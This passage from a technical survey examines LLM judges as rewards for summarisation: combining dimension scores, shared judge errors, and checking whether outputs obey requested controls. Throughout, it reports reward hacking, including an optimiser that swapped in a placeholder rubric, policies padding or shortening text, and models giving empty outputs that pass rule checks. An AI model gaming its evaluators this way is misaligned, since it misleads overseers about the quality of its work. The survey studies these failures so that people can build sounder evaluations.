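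The size of that jump is uncertain because the two percentages may cover different cases. The test sets with scored explanations had fewer than 20 cases each, and no single set that small can produce both figures. The unchanged precision is still good evidence that the optimiser had adapted to the judge rather than improved the work.

Wahi also tried to improve a judge of code quality by rewriting its rubric. The judge's scores exactly matched the reference scores for 46.3% of 54 software directories at the start and 42.6% after four rounds of changes. Having the judge write its reasons before its score, with the same rubric, raised the match rate to 51.9%. That is the largest gain in the paper's comparison, but it means 28 directories matched instead of the original 25. A language model supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 directories.

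In an earlier version of the system, the optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring software could then no longer read the judge's replies, so it filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder as the best rubric. Wahi's remedy is to let fixed checks overrule the judge. One such check tests whether a new prompt still produces output in the required format. These checks catch broken output, but they don't measure how good an explanation is.

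The choice of judge also affects how well an optimised prompt works with other judges. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) tuned prompts for answering legal questions against a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and a strict one, DeepSeek-V3. Prompts tuned on the lenient judge carried over to the strict one better than the reverse, and sometimes beat prompts tuned directly on the strict judge. The paper therefore recommends optimising with lenient judges. A developer who cares about readers would still need to test this advice with human graders, because a habit that both judges overrate would carry over just as well as a real improvement.

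## Rewarding several dimensions at once

Padding may raise a summary's completeness score but should lower its conciseness score, so a model gains less from padding when both are rewarded than when only completeness is. In experiments, careful ways of combining scores have given better and more even results than adding them, though much of the evidence comes from the same judges that supplied the rewards. Rewarding several dimensions gives only weak protection when a single trick raises every score, and tests of language models as judges suggest that their mistakes overlap a lot.

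### What a single score loses

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains reward hacking with its Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Readers value many things in a text, including truth, tone and safety, but a judge compresses them into one number, so texts that readers would value very differently can earn the same score. In the paper's example, a flawed judge gives a valid mathematical proof and a fabricated argument equal scores.

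If two kinds of text earn the same high score, training tends to favour the one that is easier to produce, and a fabricated argument is usually easier to produce than a proof. Wang, Tian and colleagues add that policies and judges adapt to each other during training, which can preserve a judge's blind spots. The hypothesis helps classify known failures but doesn't predict how much a particular judge will miss.

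One reason to score dimensions separately is that two texts with the same overall score may differ on individual dimensions. But the usual training methods need a single reward for each text, so the developer has to combine the dimension scores, and a poorly chosen formula makes such texts tie again.

### Adding, multiplying or taking the lowest

Suppose a judge scores faithfulness (a) and completeness (b) from 0 to 1. The table shows four ways to combine the two scores. The harmonic mean is 2ab/(a + b).

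| Scores | Average | Minimum | Product | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

The average and the sum both give a lopsided summary the same reward as an even one with the same total. The other three formulas give the even one a higher reward. But the minimum gives the last two summaries the same reward, although one is better on one dimension and no worse on the other.

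The formula also determines which tricks are rewarded. For example, a trick might change a summary's two scores from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.4. The sum rises from 1.2 to 1.3, so training on the sum would reinforce the trick. The product stays at 0.36, the harmonic mean falls from 0.60 to 0.55, and the minimum falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

Formulas that give the most weight to the lowest score work best when the scores are on comparable scales. If a judge rarely gives more than 0.7 for relevance but often gives 0.95 for coherence, the minimum will nearly always be the relevance score, even for summaries that readers find relevant but badly organised.

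### Rewarding the lowest score

Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning*, trained small summarisers on UniEval's scores for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Their simpler method uses the lowest of the four scores as the reward, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. A summary with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6 before the penalty. The dimension that sets the reward can differ between summaries.

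Their other method keeps the four rewards separate and combines their gradients. A gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise a reward fastest. Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, meaning that a small step along one of them lowers the other reward. The method then replaces gradient g with

g − (g · h ÷ ‖h‖²) h,

where h is the gradient it conflicts with. This removes the part of g that works against h. After treating every conflicting pair, the method adds up the adjusted gradients.

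For example, a model with only two parameters might have a gradient of (1, 0) for consistency and (−1, 1) for fluency. These sum to (0, 1), and a small step in that direction improves fluency but does nothing for consistency. The adjustment changes the two gradients to (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), which sum to (0.5, 1.5). A small step in that direction improves both.

Ryu and colleagues compared these methods with adding the four scores into a single reward and with adding the four training losses (the quantities that training minimises). The table gives UniEval's scores for the largest summariser on BillSum, a collection of US legislation.

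| Training | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.884 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.843 | 0.864 |
| Sum of scores | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.465 | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| Sum of losses | 0.892 | 0.887 | 0.872 | 0.861 | 0.878 |
| Lowest score | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.886 |
| Adjusted gradients | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.871 | 0.886 |

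When the reward was the sum of the four scores, fluency collapsed while the other three dimensions improved. The total fell from 3.46 before training to 3.23 afterwards, although the policy was trained to increase it. Trading fluency for the other dimensions doesn't explain that drop, so something must have gone wrong with the training itself. One possible cause is that a sum of four scores is much larger than a single score, so a penalty of the same strength is weaker relative to the reward. Adding the losses worked nearly as well as the two new methods, so the experiment is weak evidence against addition in general.

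A second judge is little help if it doesn't measure the dimension that fails. Two other automatic measures, BERTScore and QuestEval (which tests whether the summary and the document answer the same questions), were both highest in this comparison for the policy whose fluency had collapsed.

Ryu and colleagues also tested their two methods with judges that had not been used as rewards in training. ChatGPT rated the new BillSum summaries higher than the original model's on all four dimensions. Three people with experience of government documents rated summaries of ten documents, and their average accuracy rating rose from 3.81 to 4.17 with the lowest-score method and to 4.42 with adjusted gradients. On news articles, the two methods raised UniEval's average from 0.867 to 0.885 and 0.891 but lowered QuestEval's score from 0.594 to about 0.555.

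The summaries also got much shorter. On BillSum, the average length for one model fell from 73 words to 39 and 37. The human raters scored brevity and whether a summary kept to the most important information, but they were not asked directly what was missing. In an example that Ryu and colleagues present as an improvement, the original summary describes a thief taking a phone from a man dying in the street. The new version includes the theft but omits that the man was dying.

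### Multiplying the scores

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, apply the product rule to a language model with 7 billion parameters. They consider Ryu and colleagues' gradient method too expensive for models of this kind, because it compares gradients for every pair of dimensions. Their method, hypervolume optimisation (HVO), needs only the scores. It builds on GRPO and compares each summary with the rest of its group. With the default settings, the reward for a summary is the product, over all dimensions, of

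min(0.99, score − lowest score in the group + 0.1).

With two dimensions, the reward is the area of a rectangle whose sides are the summary's distances above the group's lowest score on each dimension. With more dimensions it becomes a volume, hence the name. Suppose the lowest score in the group is 0.70 on both dimensions. A summary with scores of 0.90 and 0.80 earns 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.020, and one with 0.85 on both earns 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. Their scores have the same sum, but the summary with even scores gets the larger reward.

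HVO measures each score relative to the worst in the group, so it rewards balance within the group and ignores how low the scores are overall. If every summary in the group scores 0.3 for fluency, they all get the same fluency factor of 0.1, and the reward doesn't mark fluency as the policy's weak point, whereas the plain minimum would.

When Song, Liu and colleagues used UniEval's scores alone, the summaries became far too short. They attribute this to instability in GRPO. But Ryu and colleagues' summaries also shrank under UniEval, with a different training algorithm, so the judge itself may favour short texts. The remedy was an extra score for length:

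1 ÷ (1 + (x/16)²),

where x is the gap between the summary's compression ratio (document length divided by summary length) and the average ratio for human summaries. If people compress documents 14-fold on average and the policy compresses one 30-fold, x is 16 and the length score is 0.5.

Compared with GRPO on an equally weighted sum, HVO raised UniEval's average from 0.922 to 0.943 on news and from 0.912 to 0.928 on BillSum. The clearest benefit was for consistency on BillSum, where the untrained model scored 0.843. Training on the sum lowered this to 0.823, while HVO raised it to 0.853. All these figures, and the paper's separate hypervolume score, come from UniEval, which was also the training judge. They show that HVO raises UniEval's scores more than the sum does, but not whether it helps readers. The paper also compares the trained model with GPT-4, which scored 0.921 on news but was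 not trained on UniEval's scores in this experiment.

### Giving more weight to scores that vary

A policy may master one dimension long before another. Once nearly every summary is concise, the small remaining differences in conciseness scores are mostly noise, but a fixed weighting keeps feeding them into training. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, adjust the weights at every step to reduce this noise. SAW stands for stage-aware weighting. For each dimension it computes the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the scores in the current batch divided by their mean:

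weight of a dimension = its coefficient ÷ the sum of all the coefficients.

If conciseness averages 9.5 with a standard deviation of 0.19, its coefficient of variation is 0.02. If quality averages 8 with a standard deviation of 0.8, its coefficient is 0.10. Conciseness then gets a weight of 0.17 and quality 0.83.

SAW can be added to GRPO, where its weights apply to the scores before they are summed, or to a variant called GDPO. GRPO loses information when it divides by the standard deviation. In a group of two summaries, one that wins by a point on one dimension gets the same advantage as one that wins by a point on both. GDPO standardises each dimension separately and then adds the results, so a summary that wins on both gets a larger advantage. But standardising also inflates tiny differences in a dimension the policy has already mastered. SAW shrinks them again by applying its weights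 after standardisation. It multiplies the weights by the number of dimensions to keep the total the same size.

He, Bi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with Gemini 3 Flash scoring quality and conciseness out of 10 each. The total was 14.69 before training. Training with GRPO raised it to 18.20, or 18.80 with SAW added. Training with GDPO raised it to 18.80, or 19.07 with SAW. Gemini 3 Flash used the same scoring procedure for the rewards and the test scores, so these too are gains in the training judge's scores.

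The researchers also trained models to call software tools, and tested them more independently by measuring their accuracy on a public benchmark. SAW improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points across two model sizes and both algorithms, but it added less than 3% to the time for each training step, compared with about 160% to 190% for a method that computes weights from gradients.

Scores can vary widely even when there is nothing useful to learn from them. A judge that gave random scores would produce a high coefficient and gain weight. A newly discovered trick could have the same effect if only some summaries in the batch used it. SAW might then increase the reward for the trick just as it started to spread. He, Bi and colleagues didn't test for this, and they tried only two dimensions at a time.

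### Adding a reward against invention

Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, give a more direct example of one reward limiting the abuse of another. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to keep a running summary of a long conversation or scientific paper. After each new passage, the model rewrites the summary within a fixed length. Another model then uses the summary to help it respond to the user or answer questions about the paper.

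The task reward measured how accurately the final summary described the user, or how well the other model answered the questions. A sufficiency reward measured how much each summary helped a critic model predict what would be needed later, such as the correct answers. Sufficiency alone invites guessing, because a plausible invention can help the prediction without any support in the source. The consistency reward is meant to prevent this. It is the average, over the words or word pieces in the summary, of

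log q(word | previous summary and latest input) − log q(word | no context),

where q is the critic's probability. A supported statement becomes more probable when the critic can see the source. An invented one generally doesn't, so it lowers the average.

GPT-4.1 split the final summaries into separate claims and checked each against the source. For the question score in the table, a correct answer earns one point, declining to answer earns zero, and a wrong answer loses a third of a point.

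| Rewards in training | Contradicted claims, conversations | Contradicted claims, papers | Question score, papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 4.27% | 1.06% | 66.4% |
| Without consistency | 6.48% | 0.56% | 51.5% |
| Without the task reward | 10.53% | 0.78% | 50.3% |
| Task reward only | 7.04% | 0.65% | 54.4% |

Removing the consistency reward raised the rate of contradictions in conversation summaries by 52%, as judged by GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 comes from a different company than the models used in training, so this is better evidence than a rise in the training judge's own score. The consistency reward was not enough by itself, since removing the task reward gave the highest contradiction rate in the table.

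A lower rate also doesn't mean fewer contradictions in each summary. With all three rewards, the average conversation summary contained 40.3 supported claims, compared with 22.0 without the consistency reward. These counts and the percentages of supported claims (91.8% and 89.8%) imply roughly 1.9 contradictions per summary with the consistency reward and 1.6 without it. Summaries trained with the full reward made many more claims, and each claim was more reliable, but a reader would find about as many false statements in each summary.

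For papers, contradictions were rare in every version and slightly less common without the consistency reward, but the reward did improve the question score. Jeong and colleagues phased out the sufficiency and consistency rewards midway through training, leaving only the task reward. When they kept both at full strength to the end, the question score was 57.1% instead of 66.4%.

### When one trick fools every score

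Suppose four scorers each pass 20% of bad texts. If their errors are independent, 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of bad texts get past all four. If they all make the same mistakes, 20% do, and the extra scorers add no protection.

Partly shared mistakes are nearly as bad as fully shared ones. Suppose that 10% of bad texts pass every scorer, and each scorer independently passes 11% of the rest. Each scorer still passes about 20% of bad texts, and just over 10% pass all four. Adding more scorers would hardly lower that second figure, because the texts that pass every scorer would still pass, and training would favour them under any of the combination formulas.

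Researchers have measured two kinds of shared mistakes. When one model scores several dimensions, its judgment of one can affect its scores on the others. Different models can also make the same mistakes because they have learned similar tendencies.

### One model scoring several dimensions

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) damaged texts in 18 ways, each meant to lower one quality, and recorded how far each of a judge's scores fell. Human annotators checked a sample to confirm which qualities each kind of damage should affect. The table shows some of the average drops in GPT-3.5's scores.

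| Damage | Fluency | Coherence | Agreement with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.68 |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

A false fact lowered the coherence score about 19 times as much as reordering the sentences, although coherence depends on order and not on truth. More detailed definitions made little difference. GPT-4 was better at noticing the intended damage but worse at ignoring damage irrelevant to the dimension.

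In this test the confusion made the judge too harsh, which a policy can't exploit. But the same confusion could also inflate scores. If a confident, polished style leads the judge to score every dimension higher, no dimension will act as a check on the others.

Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, find that the problem persists, using a test based on human ratings instead of deliberate damage. To test a judge on relevance, for example, they group summaries by human relevance score and split each group in half. One half contains the summaries whose other human scores differ most from their relevance score, and the other contains the rest. They then pool the corresponding halves across groups. A judge that scores relevance independently should agree with people about equally well on both pools, but one swayed by other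 dimensions will do worse on the summaries with uneven scores.

On SummEval, the gap was statistically significant for all four dimensions in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and scoring method tested. These included G-Eval with seven models. GPT-5.4-mini had the best overall results, but its agreement with people, measured by Kendall's tau, still differed by an average of 0.20 between the two halves. Larger models generally agreed better with people, but their gaps were not reliably smaller.

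Human raters can have the same fault, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in essay marking as the correlation between scores for different traits that remained after a statistical model had accounted for the expected ratings. The average for 12 LLM judges was 0.26. One group of trained human raters had values between 0 and 0.07, but another group also had 0.26. Although LLM judges are no worse than some people in this respect, the correlation is still a problem for a developer who needs separate checks.

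### Several models scoring the same quality

Using different judges should help if their mistakes differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with ensembles, each combining the scores of five reward models. In some ensembles, the models shared their initial training on general text and differed only in the random seed for their later training on human preferences. In others, the initial training also used a different seed for each model.

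Ensembles whose members didn't share their initial training did better. The researchers used the largest of these reward models to pick Reddit summaries by best-of-n, then used an even larger reward model to compare the picks with ordinary drafts. The picks scored higher 85.3% of the time for a single model, 87.3% for ensembles that shared their initial training, and 90% for ensembles that didn't. Averaging the members' scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them. Taking the lowest score was generally worse, though it did slightly better with smaller models on Reddit summaries.

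Reinforcement learning still produced flawed texts that every member of the ensemble scored highly. The share of chatbot answers containing a list rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the preferred answers in the training data had one. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the post. When the reward was factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members had learned similar associations and extended them in the same wrong way to texts unlike their training data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion mathematically, showing that independent errors average out as an ensemble grows, but a shared bias remains and the policy learns to exploit it.

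Those reward models all learned from the same preference data, so one might hope for more variety from separately developed LLM judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

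k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between their errors).

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similarly correlated judges could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Claude and Gemini were the most strongly correlated pair, so choosing models from different companies did not guarantee different mistakes.

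Some of those 51 items may have had doubtful answers, because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. In a separate test of choosing the better of two chatbot responses, it was worth 2.0 votes. Neither task is summary scoring, though deciding whether one sentence follows from another is close to checking a summary's faithfulness.

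The earlier example with partly shared mistakes has an error correlation of 0.44, a little higher than Kohli's average of 0.39. At 0.39, the same calculation predicts that four scorers would all pass about 9% of bad texts. The figure is nearer 5% if texts differ gradually in how misleading they are, instead of dividing into those that fool every scorer and those that don't. That is still about 30 times the 0.16% expected if the scorers' errors were independent.

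### Making the scores less alike

Changing the prompt does little to separate the dimensions. Hu and colleagues told the judge to consider only the stated criterion and saw slight, unstable improvements. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows earlier advice to judge each criterion in a separate request, so that the verdict on one can't influence the next. That advice has mixed support. Li and Chaturvedi compared separate requests with a single joint one across four kinds of text. Separate requests clearly narrowed the gap for Qwen3 32B, made little difference for Llama 3.3 70B, and slightly widened the gap for Gemma 3 27B.

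Li and Chaturvedi also built a remedy, DimCheck. The judge first writes its reasons for a score. A language model then goes through the other dimensions one at a time and deletes any reasons that belong only to them, such as clumsy grammar given as a reason for a low relevance score. The judge then gives a new score based on the remaining reasons. On SummEval, DimCheck cut the average gap from 0.30 to 0.28 for Llama, from 0.26 to 0.22 for Gemma and from 0.25 to 0.24 for Qwen, while agreement with people stayed about the same. The gaps remained significant on all four dimensions.

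Changing how the judge measures a dimension had a larger effect. FActScore, an older method, breaks a summary into small claims and reports the share that the source supports, much as FineSurE counts key facts. On SummEval's consistency dimension, its gap with the same three models was 0.05 to 0.06, which was not statistically significant. When the models instead explained their reasoning and gave an overall rating, the gap was 0.12 to 0.22. Counting claims leaves less room for an overall impression to affect the score, but it doesn't make the model better at deciding whether the source supports a claim, so two models may still make the same mistake about a false statement.

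## Judging whether a text obeys a requested control

A user may want a summary of at most 50 words, a timeline, or a summary that concentrates on costs. Scoring the result means checking both whether the text is good and whether it changed as the user asked. A single score for both can hide a failure on either one. Models trained only to pass obedience checks have learned to pass them with text that has almost no content. LLM judges have become better at these checks since 2023, but they still miss many violations.

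### Good summaries that disobey and bad ones that obey

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the Mill Bridge article that covers only the cost of repairs, in at most ten words. One model writes: "The council has closed Mill Bridge after an inspection found cracks. Repairs will cost £2 million, and the bridge will reopen in May." This is a good summary, but it ignores both parts of the request. Another model writes: "Cost repairs bridge £2 million cost." This obeys the request but is barely English. If a judge gives the first summary 5 for quality and 1 for obedience, and the second 1 for quality and 5 for obedience, both average 3.

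Strong models fail in the second way too. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request, and it answered with a full explanation that three LLM judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When they added that the answer must contain exactly five numbers, the model's whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality.

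Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to separate the two questions. For a request x, a control c and a text y,

log p(y|x, c) = log p(c|y, x) + log p(y|x) − log p(c|x).

The first term on the right is high when the text satisfies the control, and the second is high when the text is a likely answer to the request alone. The last term is the same for every text. A program that checks only the control measures the first term but not the second.

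### Rules, judgement and empty compliance

A program can check some controls exactly. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) presents 58 such controls in a test called IFBench, including a word range and a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Controls on focus and style need a person or an LLM judge. The table gives examples of both kinds, each with a way that a policy could pass without doing what the user wanted.

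| Request | Check | Empty way to pass |
|---|---|---|
| At most 50 words | Count the words | Leave out the key facts |
| Mention "structural survey" | Search for the phrase | Paste it in anywhere |
| Use bullet points | Look for the bullets | Put bullets before sentence fragments |
| Focus on costs | LLM judge | Add an opening line about costs to an ordinary summary |
| Write for children | LLM judge | Add a friendly greeting to an unchanged text |
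| Put completeness before conciseness | Count the key facts | Write long summaries whatever the user asks |

Training on rules alone produces the kind of behaviour in the first three rows. Pyatkin and colleagues asked a model trained this way for the most profitable price for a shop's flowers, in at least 972 words, with certain keywords and some highlighted passages. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and did not solve the problem. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same kind of reward. The reward reached its maximum by step 180, while the median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5.

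Yoon and colleagues found that, across five model set-ups, training on rule checks raised the share of IFBench prompts on which the models obeyed the control from 27% to 45%, but lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality against the request without the added control, so some of the drop could be an unavoidable result of obeying a difficult control. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had already obeyed before training, so obeying the control can't explain the whole drop.

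All three groups of researchers tried adding a second signal. When a response followed the instructions, Pyatkin and colleagues raised its reward if a general reward model also scored it highly and lowered it if not. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chatbot answers, had dropped from 33.5 to 21.3, and this change brought it back up to 31.6. But the gain on IFBench shrank from 19 points to about 4.5.

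Yoon and colleagues used probabilities instead of a judge. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the control and once without it, and the researchers measure each answer's per-token probability given the request alone. During training, a response that satisfies at least one of the controls earns a bonus if its probability falls between those two values, and no reward if it is above the higher one. With this method, obedience rose from 27% to 35% and quality stayed at about 4.6. The upper limit matters because highly repetitive text is also highly probable. When the researchers simply rewarded probability, one model's responses more than tripled in length and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

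Goldstein and colleagues include content among the requirements. Their prompts ask for a document with an outline, and an LLM judge checks whether each section covers specified points. A response that satisfies only the format gets little reward, and the collapse in length did not occur. The trained model's score on their own test rose from 0.42 to 0.82, but that test uses the same scoring as the reward, and in a separate check the judge's F1 against human verdicts was only 0.73. On two outside tests with LLM judges, the gains were less than one percentage point, whereas training on rules alone was followed by small losses.

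### Comparing outputs under opposite requests

A high completeness score doesn't show that a model responded to a request for completeness, because it may write that way for everyone. A better test gives the model the same source twice, with opposite requests:

control effect = average of (score when asked for more − score when asked for less).

Suppose summariser A scores 0.85 for completeness when asked to be complete and 0.84 when asked to be concise, while summariser B scores 0.70 and 0.45. A scores higher when asked to be complete, but its control effect, the difference between its two scores, is 0.01, compared with 0.25 for B. Only B lets users choose between a full summary and a brief one.

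Subtracting one score from the other also cancels any constant bias in the judge, such as adding 0.1 to every score. But if a judge uses only half of the scale, the difference halves, so control effects from different judges are still not directly comparable. The share of sources whose score moves in the requested direction depends less on the scale. If ties count as half, this share would be about 50% for a model that ignored the request.

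Pairing outputs by source also reduces the number of outputs a developer needs. About three quarters of the variance in GPT-5's scores for Landesberg's chatbot replies was between prompts. If summaries are similar, comparing outputs for the same source removes the between-source variance, and a developer would need only about a quarter as many outputs as in a test that used different sources for the two requests.

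Pairing outputs doesn't remove a bias that changes with the request. If a judge mistakes length for completeness, a model can produce a large control effect by padding its "complete" summaries. The developer can test for this by adding irrelevant sentences to some of the concise summaries and checking whether their completeness scores rise. The developer should also score the quality of both outputs, since a model could obey the request for conciseness by writing fragments.

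The same idea works for testing the judge. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests whether models keep to users' constraints over a conversation. It checked candidate judges on answers that satisfied a constraint and answers that violated it, and reported accuracy on each group separately. A judge that approved everything would get 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

### InstruSum

*Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) introduced InstruSum, an early large test of LLM judges on controlled summaries. The researchers chose BBC articles of about 1,000 to 1,200 words and wrote 100 requests for them, such as a bulleted history of a gold mine or the views of Democrats and Republicans on trusting the World Health Organization. Four OpenAI models each wrote a summary for every request, and the researchers edited a model's draft to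 make a fifth.

Three crowd workers ranked the five summaries on overall quality, missing information and irrelevant information, all in relation to the request. They also marked factual errors. Liu and colleagues had first tried rating scales, but the workers agreed too little. Ranking still took about half an hour per article, and only around 5% of applicants did well enough in the qualifying tests. On pairs of summaries, the workers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.44 for overall quality, 0.37 for missing information and 0.26 for irrelevant information.

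InstruSum didn't score obedience separately. A summary could lose places for ignoring the bullet points or for being poorly written, and the overall ranking wouldn't show which. Workers' overall rankings correlated more strongly with missing information than with irrelevant information, so the workers seem to have cared more about omissions than about irrelevant additions.

Liu and colleagues then tested 40 judging methods, combining 11 language models with up to four procedures each: scoring one summary, comparing two, ranking all five, and using the probability of certain words as a score. The table gives Kendall's tau between the judgments of two versions of GPT-4 and the human rankings of individual summaries.

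| Judge and procedure | Overall | Missing information | Irrelevant information |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 version, comparing pairs | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| March 2023 version, scoring one | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| March 2023 version, ranking all five | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| November 2023 version, comparing pairs | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| November 2023 version, scoring one | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
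| November 2023 version, ranking all five | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

Several methods did much better at ranking the five systems by their average scores. Llama 2 13B, a small model, ranked them in the same order as people did, although its tau for individual summaries was only 0.04. When the March version of GPT-4 chose one of the five summaries for each request, people scored its choices 3.5 out of 5 on average. Random choices would have averaged 3.3, and always choosing GPT-4's own summary would have averaged 4.0.

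Liu and colleagues directly compared the March version's pairwise judgments with the workers'. Its agreement with the workers on overall quality was 0.28, compared with 0.44 among the workers. The November version might have done better, since it ranked individual summaries more accurately.

Length explains part of the gap. Liu and colleagues compared human and GPT-4 preferences with a rule that always picks the longer summary. On overall quality, the rule's agreement was 0.11 with people and 0.30 with GPT-4. People favoured longer summaries on one of the other two dimensions and shorter ones on the other, while GPT-4 favoured longer ones on both. The paper appears to swap the labels for these two dimensions here, because people should prefer longer summaries when looking for missing information and shorter ones when looking for irrelevant information.

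This bias also affected a comparison of summarisers. GPT-4 judged the much longer summaries of some Llama 2 models to be better than its own. When Liu and colleagues controlled for length, none of the models had a clear advantage over GPT-4. A judge with this bias would be a poor check on whether a summariser had followed a request to be concise.

### Newer judges and individual requirements

More recent tests give the judge a list of requirements and ask about each one. For *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), people labelled whether 6,011 responses met each requirement in 842 sets of instructions. One response counted as better than another only if it met every requirement the other met and at least one more. The table compares the judges' rankings with these labels, using Kendall's tau, and gives the judges' F1 at finding violated requirements.

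| Judge | Ranking, with a list of requirements | Ranking, by overall comparison | F1 on violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.76 | – | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.61 | – | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Best dedicated reward model | – | 0.13 | – |

The best judge scored much closer to people than to the weaker judges. The human scores came from two annotators and an inspector, so a single reader might not do as well. Judges did better on numerical and format requirements than on style and situational requirements, such as playing a role. They were worse at ranking responses from stronger models, whose responses tend to differ less.

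IF-RewardBench measures obedience with quality held roughly constant. For each set of instructions, all the responses came from the same model, and reviewers removed pairs in which the less obedient response was better written. This makes the labels cleaner but leaves out cases where good writing distracts a judge from a missed requirement. LLMBar, an older test, includes such cases, and Wen and colleagues found that the best judges now get most of LLMBar right.

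When most responses obey the requested control, a judge can have high accuracy without detecting any failures. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had judges label 653 requirements as met, partly met or not met. People had labelled 555 as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 85% of the time. Only three of the 11 judge set-ups beat that. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 86%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82% to 83%.

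Claude Sonnet 4.6 nevertheless had the highest average F1 when all three labels counted equally, at 0.64, compared with 0.31 for always answering "met". The judges' most common mistake on partly met requirements was to give full credit, so training on their verdicts would reward a policy for only partly meeting a requirement. Verdicts also varied between runs of the same judge. Over five runs with reasoning turned on, GPT-5.2 changed its verdict at least once on 15% of requirements and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5%.

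A judge's verdicts depend on the procedure as well as the model. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin et al., 2026) tested judges on requirements about which four LLM judges had disagreed. GPT-4.1 was right 63% of the time when it checked a whole list at once without giving reasons, and 82% when it checked each requirement separately and gave reasons first (chance was 50%). When three judges checked whole lists without giving reasons, all on the same responses from one model, the share of requirements they judged to be met ranged from 55% (GPT-5.1) to 80% (GPT-4o). With separate checks and reasons, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%.

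Pan and colleagues list format among the harder things for LLM judges to assess, which seems to contradict Wen and colleagues. But Pan and colleagues discarded every requirement on which the four judges initially agreed, so their test contains few easy questions about format. Checking format with a program would avoid the problem in either case.

The best judges in IF-RewardBench came closer to people than GPT-4 did in InstruSum, but these tests don't show that judges now do as well as people. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two tests use different tasks and measures of agreement. Stronger models have come out since. None of the three newer tests measures degree, such as whether one summary is more concise than another, which is what a user adjusting a summary would notice.

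### Choosing a check

A program should check anything it can count or search for, because an LLM judge would only add mistakes to a task like counting words. A separate score should measure quality, so that an empty response doesn't pass.

For focus, completeness and other controls that need judgement, one strong LLM judge is probably adequate for comparing the average control effects of several models. It should check one requirement at a time and give reasons before its verdict. The developer should first test it on texts known to violate the request, and on padded texts if the control affects length. This advice applies only to models that haven't been trained on that judge's scores, because such training could teach them to exploit the partial compliance that judges tend to overlook.

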